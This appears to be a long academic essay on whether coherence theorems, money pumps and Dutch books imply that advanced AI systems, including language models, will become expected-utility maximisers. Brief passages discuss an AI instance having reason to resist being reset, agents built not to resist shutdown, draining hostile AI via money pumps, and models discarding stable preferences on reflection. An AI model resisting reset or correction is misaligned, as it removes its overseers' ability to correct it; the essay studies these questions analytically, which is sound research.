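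| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Dominated strategies and preferences |
| Dutch-book theorem | Incoherent probabilities allow a sure loss | Any constraint on preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities | A reason for preferences to be complete and transitive, which it assumes |

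The complete class theorem comes closest. Suppose someone can pay 1 coin to bet on heads or tails in a coin toss, and a winning bet returns 3 coins. Neither bet dominates refusing to play, since each loses a coin if it is wrong. But picking a side at random has an expected gain of half a coin however the toss turns out, so it dominates refusing. So no probability of heads makes refusing the best choice, because a bet on the more likely side always has an expected gain of at least half a coin. The theorem extends this to any number of possible situations. It applies only if the agent can already rank every result, and coherence arguments are meant partly to settle whether advanced agents will be able to do that.

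Completeness is a substantive requirement because it rules out what Thornley calls a preferential gap, where an agent has no preference between two options but isn't indifferent between them either. An agent with a preferential gap may seem indifferent if it sometimes chooses each option, so Thornley's test is to improve one of them slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two piles of ten dollar bills will switch to whichever pile gets an eleventh. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar.

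The agent prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, and has no preference between the album and either of them. No utility function fits these preferences, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg with a dollar and the egg alone, which differ in utility. The agent also seems easy to exploit. It might trade the egg and dollar for the album, and then trade the album for the egg alone. It would then have lost a dollar, even if it knew about both trades in advance.

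However, the agent's preferences don't force it to do this. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option the agent has already turned down. Once it has given up A+, it won't accept A, so it keeps the album (B). Refusing the trade doesn't go against its preferences, because it has no preference between A and B.

Thornley also argues that the policy never conflicts with the agent's preferences in longer sequences, provided that those preferences are transitive and the agent can foresee the offers. An agent with foresight gives up an option only if some later result is no worse than that option. Suppose the agent had turned down A, and the policy then forced it to pass over B, which is worse than A, and take C, which is worse than B. By transitivity, C would also be worse than A, so the agent would not have turned down A.

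An agent can therefore avoid dominated strategies without maximising expected utility. Petersen (2023) formalises this in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* with a rule for choosing among whole plans instead of single trades. He derives conditions under which agents with incomplete preferences neither accept sure losses nor pass up sure gains.

If preferences can be incomplete, the case for the other axioms is weaker too. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives a money pump for every axiom, but Thornley notes that the pumps for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity assume Completeness. Gustafsson's pump for Completeness assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent still has. Thornley's policy violates that assumption because the agent's choices also depend on what it has turned down. Gustafsson might be right about what rationality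 requires, but predicting how AI will behave also requires assuming that advanced systems will ignore their past options, and Thornley sees little reason to believe they will.

### Whether the objection depends on a definition

Some commenters accused Thornley of redefining "coherence theorem" to deny that any exist. Oliver Habryka called the title "straightforwardly wrong", because the cited theorems exist and concern the coherence of agents. Earlier usage supports both sides. *Coherence theorems*, a page on Arbital, the explanatory website for which Yudkowsky wrote his essay, uses the term in Thornley's sense, for theorems that link incoherent preferences to dominated strategies. It also uses the term for theorems that only map coherent beliefs or decisions onto a mathematical structure, such as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

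Thornley replied that people can use the term however they like. The theorems that the argument needs don't exist under the narrow definition, and those that exist under the broad one don't support the conclusion. This seems right, although a less provocative title might have avoided the dispute.

Habryka also thought that few people had made such a strong claim. In his view, a powerful AI could violate an axiom over something trivial that never comes up and be no less worrying. He challenged Thornley to describe an intelligent and useful system with incomplete preferences that "doesn't seem very dumb". Another commenter suggested a system that lacks the resources to compare everything, and one that takes a default action whenever a situation is unlike its training. Thornley answered that his point does not depend on which situations arise, because his agent avoids dominated strategies in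 every situation it can foresee.

### Whether such agents would complete their own preferences

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent with incomplete preferences could do better by completing them. Their example of such an agent is a pair of friends who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both agree.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
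|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose half the time they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and the other half they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. With the vetoes, they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy the other half, which gives David an average utility of 2 and John 1.5. If both agree in advance to give up these vetoes, they eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half, which raises David's average to 2.5 and John's to 2.

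The agreement may need to include a random draw. If pepperoni were offered three times as often as anchovy, David would lose too much anchovy. A draw at signing could then give him a two-thirds chance of keeping his veto. Anchovy would be as common as before, on average, and pepperoni would still replace mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps like these in its preferences has an incentive to fill them, and that only a utility maximiser's preferences are stable.

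In a comment on their post, Thornley replied that the friends lose out because they judge each swap separately. He proposed the Caprice Rule, under which an agent rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by all of its utility functions and better by at least one. Friends who knew that pepperoni would follow anchovy would accept both swaps without completing any preferences. If they didn't know, they wouldn't realise they had missed anything, so the loss would give them no reason to change.

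Wentworth objected that an agent that plans ahead can still be unsure which trades it will be offered. Thornley answered that the agent can treat each choice as a lottery over what may follow and apply the same rule. Wentworth also pointed out that the Caprice Rule seems to fill in preferences gradually, since each choice restricts later ones. Thornley agreed that after a wide enough range of choices the agent would have to act as if its preferences were complete, but said this might take a very long time or never happen.

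Uncertainty may favour Wentworth and Lorell more than this exchange suggests. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether Thornley's agent gets to choose between A+ and B or between A and B. Here are two of its possible plans:

| Plan | Heads: A+ or B | Tails: A or B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Album, then egg | B | A | 50% B, 50% A |
| Egg and dollar, then album | A+ | B | 50% A+, 50% B |

The plan in the bottom row looks clearly better, because it gives the same chance of the album and replaces the plain egg with the egg and a dollar. Yet whichever way the coin lands, the agent has no preference between what the two plans give it. Thornley's policy also permits the other plan, because the agent never turns down A+ and then accepts A.

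Philosophers disagree about how an agent with incomplete preferences should choose between gambles. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that the agent must prefer one gamble to another if it offers the same chances of outcomes the agent likes better. On the rival view, the agent need not prefer that gamble if the other is guaranteed not to give an outcome the agent likes less than what the first would have given. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, presents another puzzle about incomplete preferences under uncertainty and asks whether it shows that rationality requires complete preferences.

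If Francis and Gustafsson are right, an agent that plans for everything it might face will look a lot like a utility maximiser. Suppose its preferences are incomplete because it has several utility functions, as with the two friends. If it can randomise, any plan that it can't improve on every one of them at once maximises some weighted average of them. The incompleteness would show up mainly in which plan it picked. But this requires the agent to settle on a plan early, know how likely each situation is, and stick to the plan, and real agents may do none of these things. Thornley can still conclude that no theorem shows advanced agents must have complete preferences, and he can still hope to use incomplete preferences to build agents that don't resist being shut down.

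### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects from the opposite direction. Thornley's agents fit no utility function, while Shah argues that some utility function fits any behaviour at all. The trick is to let utility depend on the whole history of events, $h$, including the agent's own actions:

$$u(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one the agent would take} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

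Any behaviour maximises some utility function. This is true of a robot that only twitches, and of the agent that paid 3 coins to get its mushroom pizza back, which may simply have liked that sequence of trades. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (AI Impacts, 2021) compares that agent to a traveller who buys a round trip and ends up back at home with less money. The airline hasn't exploited the traveller, who wanted the trip. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, also from AI Impacts, states that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence.

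Shah concludes that maximising expected utility does not make an agent goal-directed in the ordinary sense of steering the world toward some result. Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that this follows but thinks it misses an important connection between maximising expected utility and being goal-directed.

The usual reply is to restrict what utility can depend on. If it depends only on the pizza and coins the agent ends up with, the circular trades leave the agent worse off. Thornley makes the same point about his own objection, so it does not conflict with Shah's, though it may appear to. An agent that pays to go from vanilla to strawberry to chocolate and back to vanilla has a reason to change if it cares about flavours, but not if it cares about sequences of trades. We cannot predict what it will do without assuming something about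 what it cares about.

The theorems rule out no behaviour if utility can depend on complete histories, and they rule out too much if it can depend only on the state of the world at one moment, since people reasonably care whether someone kept a promise or how a result came about. A common compromise is to assume that the agent wants some resource, such as money or energy, at least as a means to other things. Wasting the resource then counts as a failure, and the theorems have consequences that we can check. But this assumption comes from knowledge of the agent or its training, not from the theorems. Grace argues that coherence arguments still imply a force toward goal-directed behaviour.

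The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted avoid this problem because they apply to short descriptions of outcomes and predict choices the researchers left out of the fitting. A function that only listed a model's past answers could not predict those choices.

### Why the case is weaker for beliefs over time

The Dutch-book theorem constrains the probabilities that an agent has at one moment. Even the price of the refundable ticket on the match is a price today. It doesn't determine what the agent will believe tomorrow if it rains. The standard rule for that is conditionalisation, under which the agent's new probability after learning that it rained, $R$, equals its old conditional probability that the match would be cancelled, $C$:

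$$P_{\text{new}}(C) = P_{\text{old}}(C \mid R)$$

There is a Dutch book for this rule as well. Suppose the agent gives rain a probability of 0.60 and prices the refundable ticket at 0.70, but will value the ticket at only 0.50 once it rains. A trader who knows this sells the agent the ticket and a bet on rain that costs 0.12 and pays 0.20. If it rains, the trader buys the ticket back at the agent's new price.

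| Agent's gain or loss | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Refundable ticket | −0.20 | 0 |
| Small bet on rain | +0.08 | −0.12 |
| Total | −0.12 | −0.12 |

The loss is certain, but it is weaker evidence of a fault than a loss from bets made at one time. When an agent accepts a whole Dutch book at once, every bet in it is acceptable given the agent's probabilities at that moment. Here, the agent is willing to buy at 0.70 before the rain and to sell at 0.50 afterwards, but it is never willing to do both at the same time. If two people who disagreed about the match made these bets, they would lose the same amount between them, and the loss would not show that either was irrational.

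The trader must also know in advance which way the agent will depart from the rule. If the new price is as likely to be 0.90 as 0.50, no set of bets made beforehand guarantees a profit. And an agent that could predict how its own price would change might refuse the early bets, just as an agent with foresight can escape the simple money pump.

Conditionalisation also assumes that the agent changes its mind only when it learns something it had considered in advance as a possibility. Suppose the agent arrived at 0.70 through an arithmetic error, notices the error after the rain starts, and corrects the figure to 0.50. It has broken the rule, and a trader who had spotted the error earlier could have profited from the correction. Keeping the price at 0.70 would have protected the agent from that Dutch book but left it with the wrong answer.

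## Whether coherence arguments apply to language models

A Dutch book shows that an incoherent agent could lose money. It doesn't show that the agent will change, because something has to turn the possible loss into a change. AI Impacts lists what this takes for an agent that repairs itself: it can detect the incoherence, the likely loss is large enough to matter, the loss motivates it to become coherent, and it can alter its own preferences. Language models rarely alter themselves, so a broader set of conditions fits them better:

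1. One entity bears the whole loss.
2. Someone actually offers the bets or trades that exploit the conflict.
3. The loss feeds back into whatever determines the system's later behaviour, such as its weights, its memory or the software around it.
4. Repairing the conflict costs less than leaving it alone.

Three kinds of system meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Condition | Chat assistant without memory | Agent with memory and a budget | Model trained on trading profit |
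|---|---|---|---|
| One entity bears the loss | Rarely | Yes, through its budget | Yes, through its total reward |
| Someone offers the bets | Rarely | If it trades with strangers | If training includes skilled opponents |
| The loss changes the system | No | Its memory may change, but not its weights | Its weights change |
| Repair is cheaper than the loss | Sometimes, but outside the model | For small groups of related claims | For claims it often trades on |

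### Three systems that could lose money

Suppose a bettor finds 10,000 pairs of questions on which a chat assistant gives conflicting probabilities of 60% and 50%. The bettor gains 0.10 on each pair, or 1,000 in total. Losing these bets doesn't change the assistant's weights, so it will lose another 0.10 on the next pair.

Usually nobody loses the 1,000, because nobody trades at the model's prices. If people bet on an assistant's advice, one user may overpay for a bet on a rise and another for a bet against it. Together they are certain to lose money, but each has made an ordinary bet that might win, and neither has reason to complain about a contradiction.

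A company that used the assistant to quote odds would bear the whole loss. It could make its odds coherent by asking both questions every time and dividing each answer by their sum, which gives 54.5% and 45.5%. This would require one extra query per bet and leave the model as incoherent as before.

Real conflicts may also be too small to exploit. The bettor in the example stakes 20,000 units and earns 1,000. Against GPT-OSS-120B, the same stakes would earn about 41 units at the average profit that Andrews and Sarkar could guarantee. The guaranteed profit reached 1% of the stake in only 6 of the 100 combinations of share and day they tested, so a 1% trading fee would have eliminated it in almost all of them. But against Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent model in their study, the bettor would earn nearly 4,000 units.

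An agent with a lasting memory and a budget is closer to the agents in the theorems, because its losses all come out of one account and it can record them. If its notes show that it priced a bet on a rise at 0.60, it can price the opposite bet at 0.40 next week. But it has to notice that it is losing, and at least one model was bad at this. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, a 2025 study of AI welfare, gave Claude Opus 4 a budget of coins for exploring several themes. The model sometimes acted as though it had run out when it had plenty left and had just been told its balance. Rewards also disrupted its stated preferences. Claude Opus 4 is now an old model, and newer ones may well track their budgets better.

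Checking the notes also takes more computation as they accumulate. An agent with 1,000 recorded probabilities has 499,500 pairs to compare and about 166 million groups of three. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) draws on the known result that checking for full coherence is NP-hard, so every known method can become impractically slow as the number of claims grows. Checks on small groups of claims stay manageable. An agent under real pressure would therefore probably repair the conflicts that lose it the most money and leave the others. The loss from a conflict depends on the stakes as well as the probabilities, because a bettor can scale up any guaranteed profit by raising the stakes, as Filbry and colleagues note. Capping the size of each trade might protect the budget with less effort than making the agent's beliefs coherent.

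The pressure is strongest on a model whose training reward is its trading profit. Ratings of separate conversations can miss a contradiction, but money adds up across them. If the true chance of a rise is $p$, a model that buys both bets at its own prices loses on average

$$(0.60 - p) + \big(0.50 - (1-p)\big) = 0.10$$

The chance $p$ cancels out, so the average reward is 0.10 lower per pair whatever the truth is, and training doesn't need to compare the two answers. But the model could also stop the loss by refusing to trade or by bidding low for every bet, and neither requires one coherent probability behind its prices.

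Dragonevskiy's experiments come closest to this case. They penalise small language models, of at most 7 billion weights, for the profit that a simulated trader can guarantee against their answers. Training cut the profit from bets on a claim and its negation about a hundredfold, and in every run the model also became more coherent on a more complex pattern left out of training. But half the runs ended with uninformative answers. Adding a reward for calibration solved this without reducing accuracy on the task. However, the 7-billion-weight model was almost perfectly coherent partly because it had become nearly certain of most of its answers, whether or not that certainty was justified.

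*Agency and Coherence* argues that incoherence becomes more harmful to an agent once other agents are coherent, because they look for incoherent agents to exploit, while an indifferent environment exposes incoherence only by chance. It adds that developers mostly train models alone, which weakens the pressure to be coherent. Even a model trained to trade would learn coherent prices mainly for what its opponents trade, and the pursuit of profit would not make its opinions on ethics or history consistent.

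### Grace's case for a force toward goals

Grace's 2021 essay for AI Impacts defends a weaker claim than the usual coherence argument. Shah had pointed out that any behaviour fits some utility function. Grace replies that we want to know which behaviour is likely, and an argument can change how likely we think a behaviour is without ruling any out.

She also distinguishes looking coherent from being coherent. An assistant might buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrade to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accept a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user ends up paying $6 for evening access. An observer could suppose the assistant wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it actually wants better memberships and lower prices, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change, which the observer can't see.

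Grace describes three ways incoherence could lead to change: the agent may reform itself, its makers or the process that selects it may favour coherence, or coherent rivals may outcompete it. She argues that the resulting agent will usually be more goal-directed. For example, an agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a rate such as twelve. It is unlikely to acquire an entirely new desire or start valuing one elaborate sequence of trades for its own sake. It will want much the same things as before and waste less effort, just as a company gets further if its new chief executives stop reversing their predecessors' plans.

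Coherence arguments seem right for an agent that already has preferences about outcomes and acts on them, but it is less clear that language models are such agents. Zhou and Ackerman found that models didn't work harder for the prizes they said they preferred, so the conflicts between those preferences may not keep the models from getting anything they are trying to get.

A model's makers seem a more promising source of pressure toward coherence, but they want a system that suits them. Suppose an owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and their AI system buys one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The system's preferences may be coherent, but the owner would still want to change them. AI Impacts notes that in such cases it is unclear whether wanting coherence adds anything to wanting a system that shares its maker's preferences. If the maker wants an assistant that does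 whatever each user asks, pressure from the maker could make the assistant more reliable without giving it goals of its own.

Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the force toward coherence is. People still make the inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, although computers have learned other things much faster than evolution produced them.

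### Which way to repair a conflict

Even an agent that notices its incoherence may have no reason, by its own values, to prefer one repair to another. Suppose an agent values an apple at exactly $1 and also at exactly $2. It buys an apple for $2 and then sells it for $1. It considers both trades fair, but it dislikes having lost a dollar. It could equally conclude that one of the trades was a mistake or that losing the dollar was fine. Grace concedes in a footnote that a truly incoherent creature might not, by its own values, want to reform.

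A common reply is that the agent can appeal to its other preferences. Money helps it get almost anything it wants, so when it compares its position now with its position two trades ago, it will see that it is worse off in every way it cares about. It can then adopt a general habit of stopping whenever two of its preferences conflict. This gives the agent a reason to stop trading in circles, and it explains well why people catch on to a money pump after a round or two.

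Coherence doesn't determine the new price of an apple, which could be $1, $2 or anything in between. In the pizza example, the agent can break its cycle by reversing any one of three preferences, and each reversal makes a different pizza its favorite. Two copies of the same incoherent agent could therefore both become fully coherent but have different preferences.

Language models can keep their answers coherent within a conversation by fitting later answers to the first one, regardless of which answer is better supported. For example, if a user asks how likely a share price is to rise and then how likely it is not to rise, the model may answer 60% and then 40%. If the user asks the questions in the other order, it may answer 50% to both. The answers within each conversation are coherent, but the chance of a rise differs by ten percentage points between the two.

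Nor can an incoherent agent rely on new evidence to sort out its beliefs. The decision theorist Boris Babic points out that Bayesian updating can make such an agent more or less coherent, depending on what it happens to observe. Suppose the agent that gives 60% and 50% is waiting for a company report. It expects a good report with a probability of 80% if the shares are going to rise, 40% if they aren't, and 60% overall. Applying Bayes' rule to each answer separately gives these results:

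| | Shares rise | Shares don't rise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 60% | 50% | 110% |
| After a good report | 80% | 33.3% | 113.3% |
| After a bad report | 30% | 75% | 105% |

The agent follows the same rule in both cases, and only luck decides whether its beliefs fit together better afterwards.

### Whether text predictors are bound to be exploitable

Coherence arguments predict that capable systems will become harder to exploit. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that language models can't become harder to exploit, no matter how large they get, because choosing likely text is a different task from choosing a valuable action.

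His main example concerns two events, A and B, that can't both happen. The model is unsure which of three hypotheses about their chances is right. When asked for a probability, it outputs the answer it predicts is most likely to come next.

| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Hypothesis 3 | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
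| Most likely answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Hypothesis 1 determines the model's answers about A and B, because the other two hypotheses disagree about them and split the remaining weight. But those two agree about "A or B", so their combined weight determines that answer. If each bet returns $100, the model will buy a bet on A for $30 and one on B for $40, and sell a bet on "A or B" for $30. Whatever it wins on the first two bets it must pay out on the third, so it loses $40 in every case. A person with the same uncertainty would average the hypotheses and get the coherent answers in the last row.

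Preferences can be incoherent in the same way. A model that is unsure which of several rankings the text will follow can choose A over B, B over C and C over A, like the majority in Condorcet's example. Goldstein traces both failures to a difference between how probabilities and expected values are calculated. The probability of "A or B" is the sum of two probabilities, while its expected value is a weighted average of two values. If A is worth 10, B is worth 20 and they are equally likely, then "A or B" is worth 15, not 30. He concludes that no amount of training will make one calculation a substitute for the other.

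The example works as he describes, but the most likely answer depends on what the model was trained to produce. If its training text came from forecasters who average their hypotheses, the most likely continuations would be 21%, 25% and 46%, so predicting text would give coherent answers. Goldstein expects models to stay uncertain about such answers, because their training data are varied and training often penalises extreme predictions. That describes pretraining reasonably well, but post-training can make a model nearly certain of what to write. For example, reinforcement learning pushed models toward always choosing the key over the hammer.

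His mechanism also fits some of the evidence poorly. When Andrews and Sarkar repeated a question, GPT-OSS-120B almost always gave the same answer. There was therefore little uncertainty about which number it would write, but its numbers still conflicted slightly.

Token probabilities can even encode values. Buchanan and Foster point out that a model choosing among options with a single token follows exactly the rule in a standard economic model of choice, the conditional logit:

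$$\Pr(i) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the score that the network gives option $i$ before it converts scores into probabilities, and economists would read it as the option's utility plus a constant. If A, B and C always have scores of 4, 2 and 0, the choices of a model that picks the most likely token will never form a cycle. A model that samples will choose A over B 88% of the time, B over C 88% and A over C 98%, and its three choices will form a cycle about 3% of the time. The formula doesn't guarantee that an option keeps its score when the alternatives or the wording change, so that consistency has to come from training.

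Dragonevskiy's conclusion is narrower than Goldstein's and seems easier to defend. In his example, which resembles the two newsletters that disagree about a drug, a text's style identifies its author 80% of the time. A bettor can then buy a bet on a claim from the ideal text predictor at 0.20 in one style and sell it back at 0.80 in the other, for a certain gain of 0.60. The model correctly treats style as evidence of who wrote a text, but a user's choice of style is not evidence about the claim. Dragonevskiy therefore attributes the problem to the training objective rather than the network, and in his experiments, adding a term that compares answers across contexts reduced it.

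#### Models that reason and use tools

A model that reasons before it answers can write out 0.4 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 21, which makes 21% by far the most likely answer. The model is still predicting text, but it can calculate an expected value by doing so. Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning and access to Python brought models' updates close to the exact answers.

Goldstein accepts much of this. He distinguishes the "agent of the model" from the "agent of the context", and grants that nothing in principle prevents a model from being coherent within one conversation, where its earlier answers are available to it. His argument is mostly about separate conversations. Reasoning helps less there, since the models Filbry and colleagues tested still contradicted themselves across chats with reasoning on. Two instances can each calculate correctly and still reach inconsistent answers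 because they started from different estimates.

Tools can connect the conversations. If every instance must look up existing prices in a shared database before quoting a new one, the whole system can avoid the Dutch book, whatever prices the model would have quoted without the database. Goldstein suggests that people might one day control hostile AI systems by draining their resources with money pumps. This could work on a system that considers each offer in a fresh conversation, but a simple record of past trades would probably prevent it, and a system that can hold resources is likely to keep such a record.

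### Reflection without any bets

A model might also remove a conflict because it prefers to be coherent, with no loss involved. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 which cards they would rather have in the game Dominion, looked for cycles in the answers, and asked whether the model wanted to remove each cycle. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles and chose to remove every one it was shown, under six versions of the question, while GPT-3.5-turbo kept some. Lucassen and colleagues see this as a possible danger, because a more capable model might also discard well-behaved but unstable preferences once it examined them. But the models only said what they wanted, and their preferences didn't change as a result.

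A 2026 experiment tested whether models prefer coherent descriptions of themselves. It used six accounts of what an AI system is, which identified the system with things such as its weights, a single conversation, all its simultaneous instances or a stable character. Each account also had an incoherent version with added contradictions, such as the claims that the system persists between conversations and that nothing persists. One account went into the system prompt as the model's identity. The model then rated from 1 to 5 how much it would like to switch to each of seven options, including a one-line description of it as an AI assistant. Five models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6, gave 29,400 ratings.

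Every coherent identity had a higher average rating than its incoherent version, although no model saw both versions together. The ratings also depended on what an identity claimed, since the incoherent account of the model as a character scored higher than the coherent account of the model as all its instances.

The larger exception was that models tended to favour the identity they already had, even when it was incoherent. Across 48 combinations of an incoherent starting identity and a set of alternatives, the starting identity had the highest average rating from the five models in 36 and the second highest in the other 12. This was mainly due to GPT-4o and Grok 4.3, which preferred the identity they had been given in every combination. GPT-4o explicitly mentioned a contradiction in only about 63 of its 840 answers. Grok 4.3 often criticised contradictions in the alternatives while overlooking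 those in its own prompt.

Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions in its own identity, and it was much less attached to incoherent identities than GPT-4o or Grok. Sometimes it decided that someone had planted the contradictions and considered only the rest of the text, which is a sensible repair. But it also sometimes defended them as productive tensions, which left the conflict unresolved and added a reason to keep it.

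These results are some evidence that models recognise incoherence and mildly dislike it, but they don't show a model repairing its beliefs. The contradictions were in a text the model had just read, and a low rating may reflect only a dislike of muddled writing. The Claude models also ran without extended reasoning and GPT-5.2 with as little as possible, so the experiment may underestimate what reflection can do. For reflection to have a lasting effect, its conclusions would have to enter the model's memory or training data, as they did when Betz and Richardson trained models on the models' own inferences.

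### What would become the maximiser

If one of these pressures produced an expected-utility maximiser, the maximiser might not be the model. Losses put pressure on whatever bears them and is able to change. For the company that quotes odds, that is the whole pricing system, and a few lines of code around an incoherent model can make that system coherent. A business that runs thousands of instances of a model could also pursue profit consistently while the instances contradict one another.

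An instance is the easiest candidate to make coherent, because all its earlier answers are in its context. But its preferences may depend on how the conversation began, and they end when the conversation does. Goldstein infers that an instance whose goals arose during a long conversation might have more reason to resist being reset, because it can't expect its successors to pursue the same goals. If its goals belonged to the model's weights, it could expect that and would lose little by being reset.

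The weights are a poorer candidate for coherence arguments because they can support opposite beliefs and preferences in different contexts. A persona is an intermediate case. Training that gives it the same values in every conversation could make thousands of instances work toward the same goal, but this would result from what the developers rewarded, not from any loss the persona suffered.

Coherent beliefs wouldn't give a model's instances a shared goal either. Suppose every instance has the same coherent beliefs, including that a share has a 55% chance of rising. One instance works for a client who wants the highest expected return, so it buys the share. Another works for a client who can't afford a loss, so it sells.

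Instances acting for different clients can also compete for the same thing without being incoherent. If two people each ask an instance to book the last room in a hotel, the instances may bid the price up from $150 to $200. An agent that cared about both clients' money would have chosen one bidder and saved $50, but each instance was trying to get the room for its own client.
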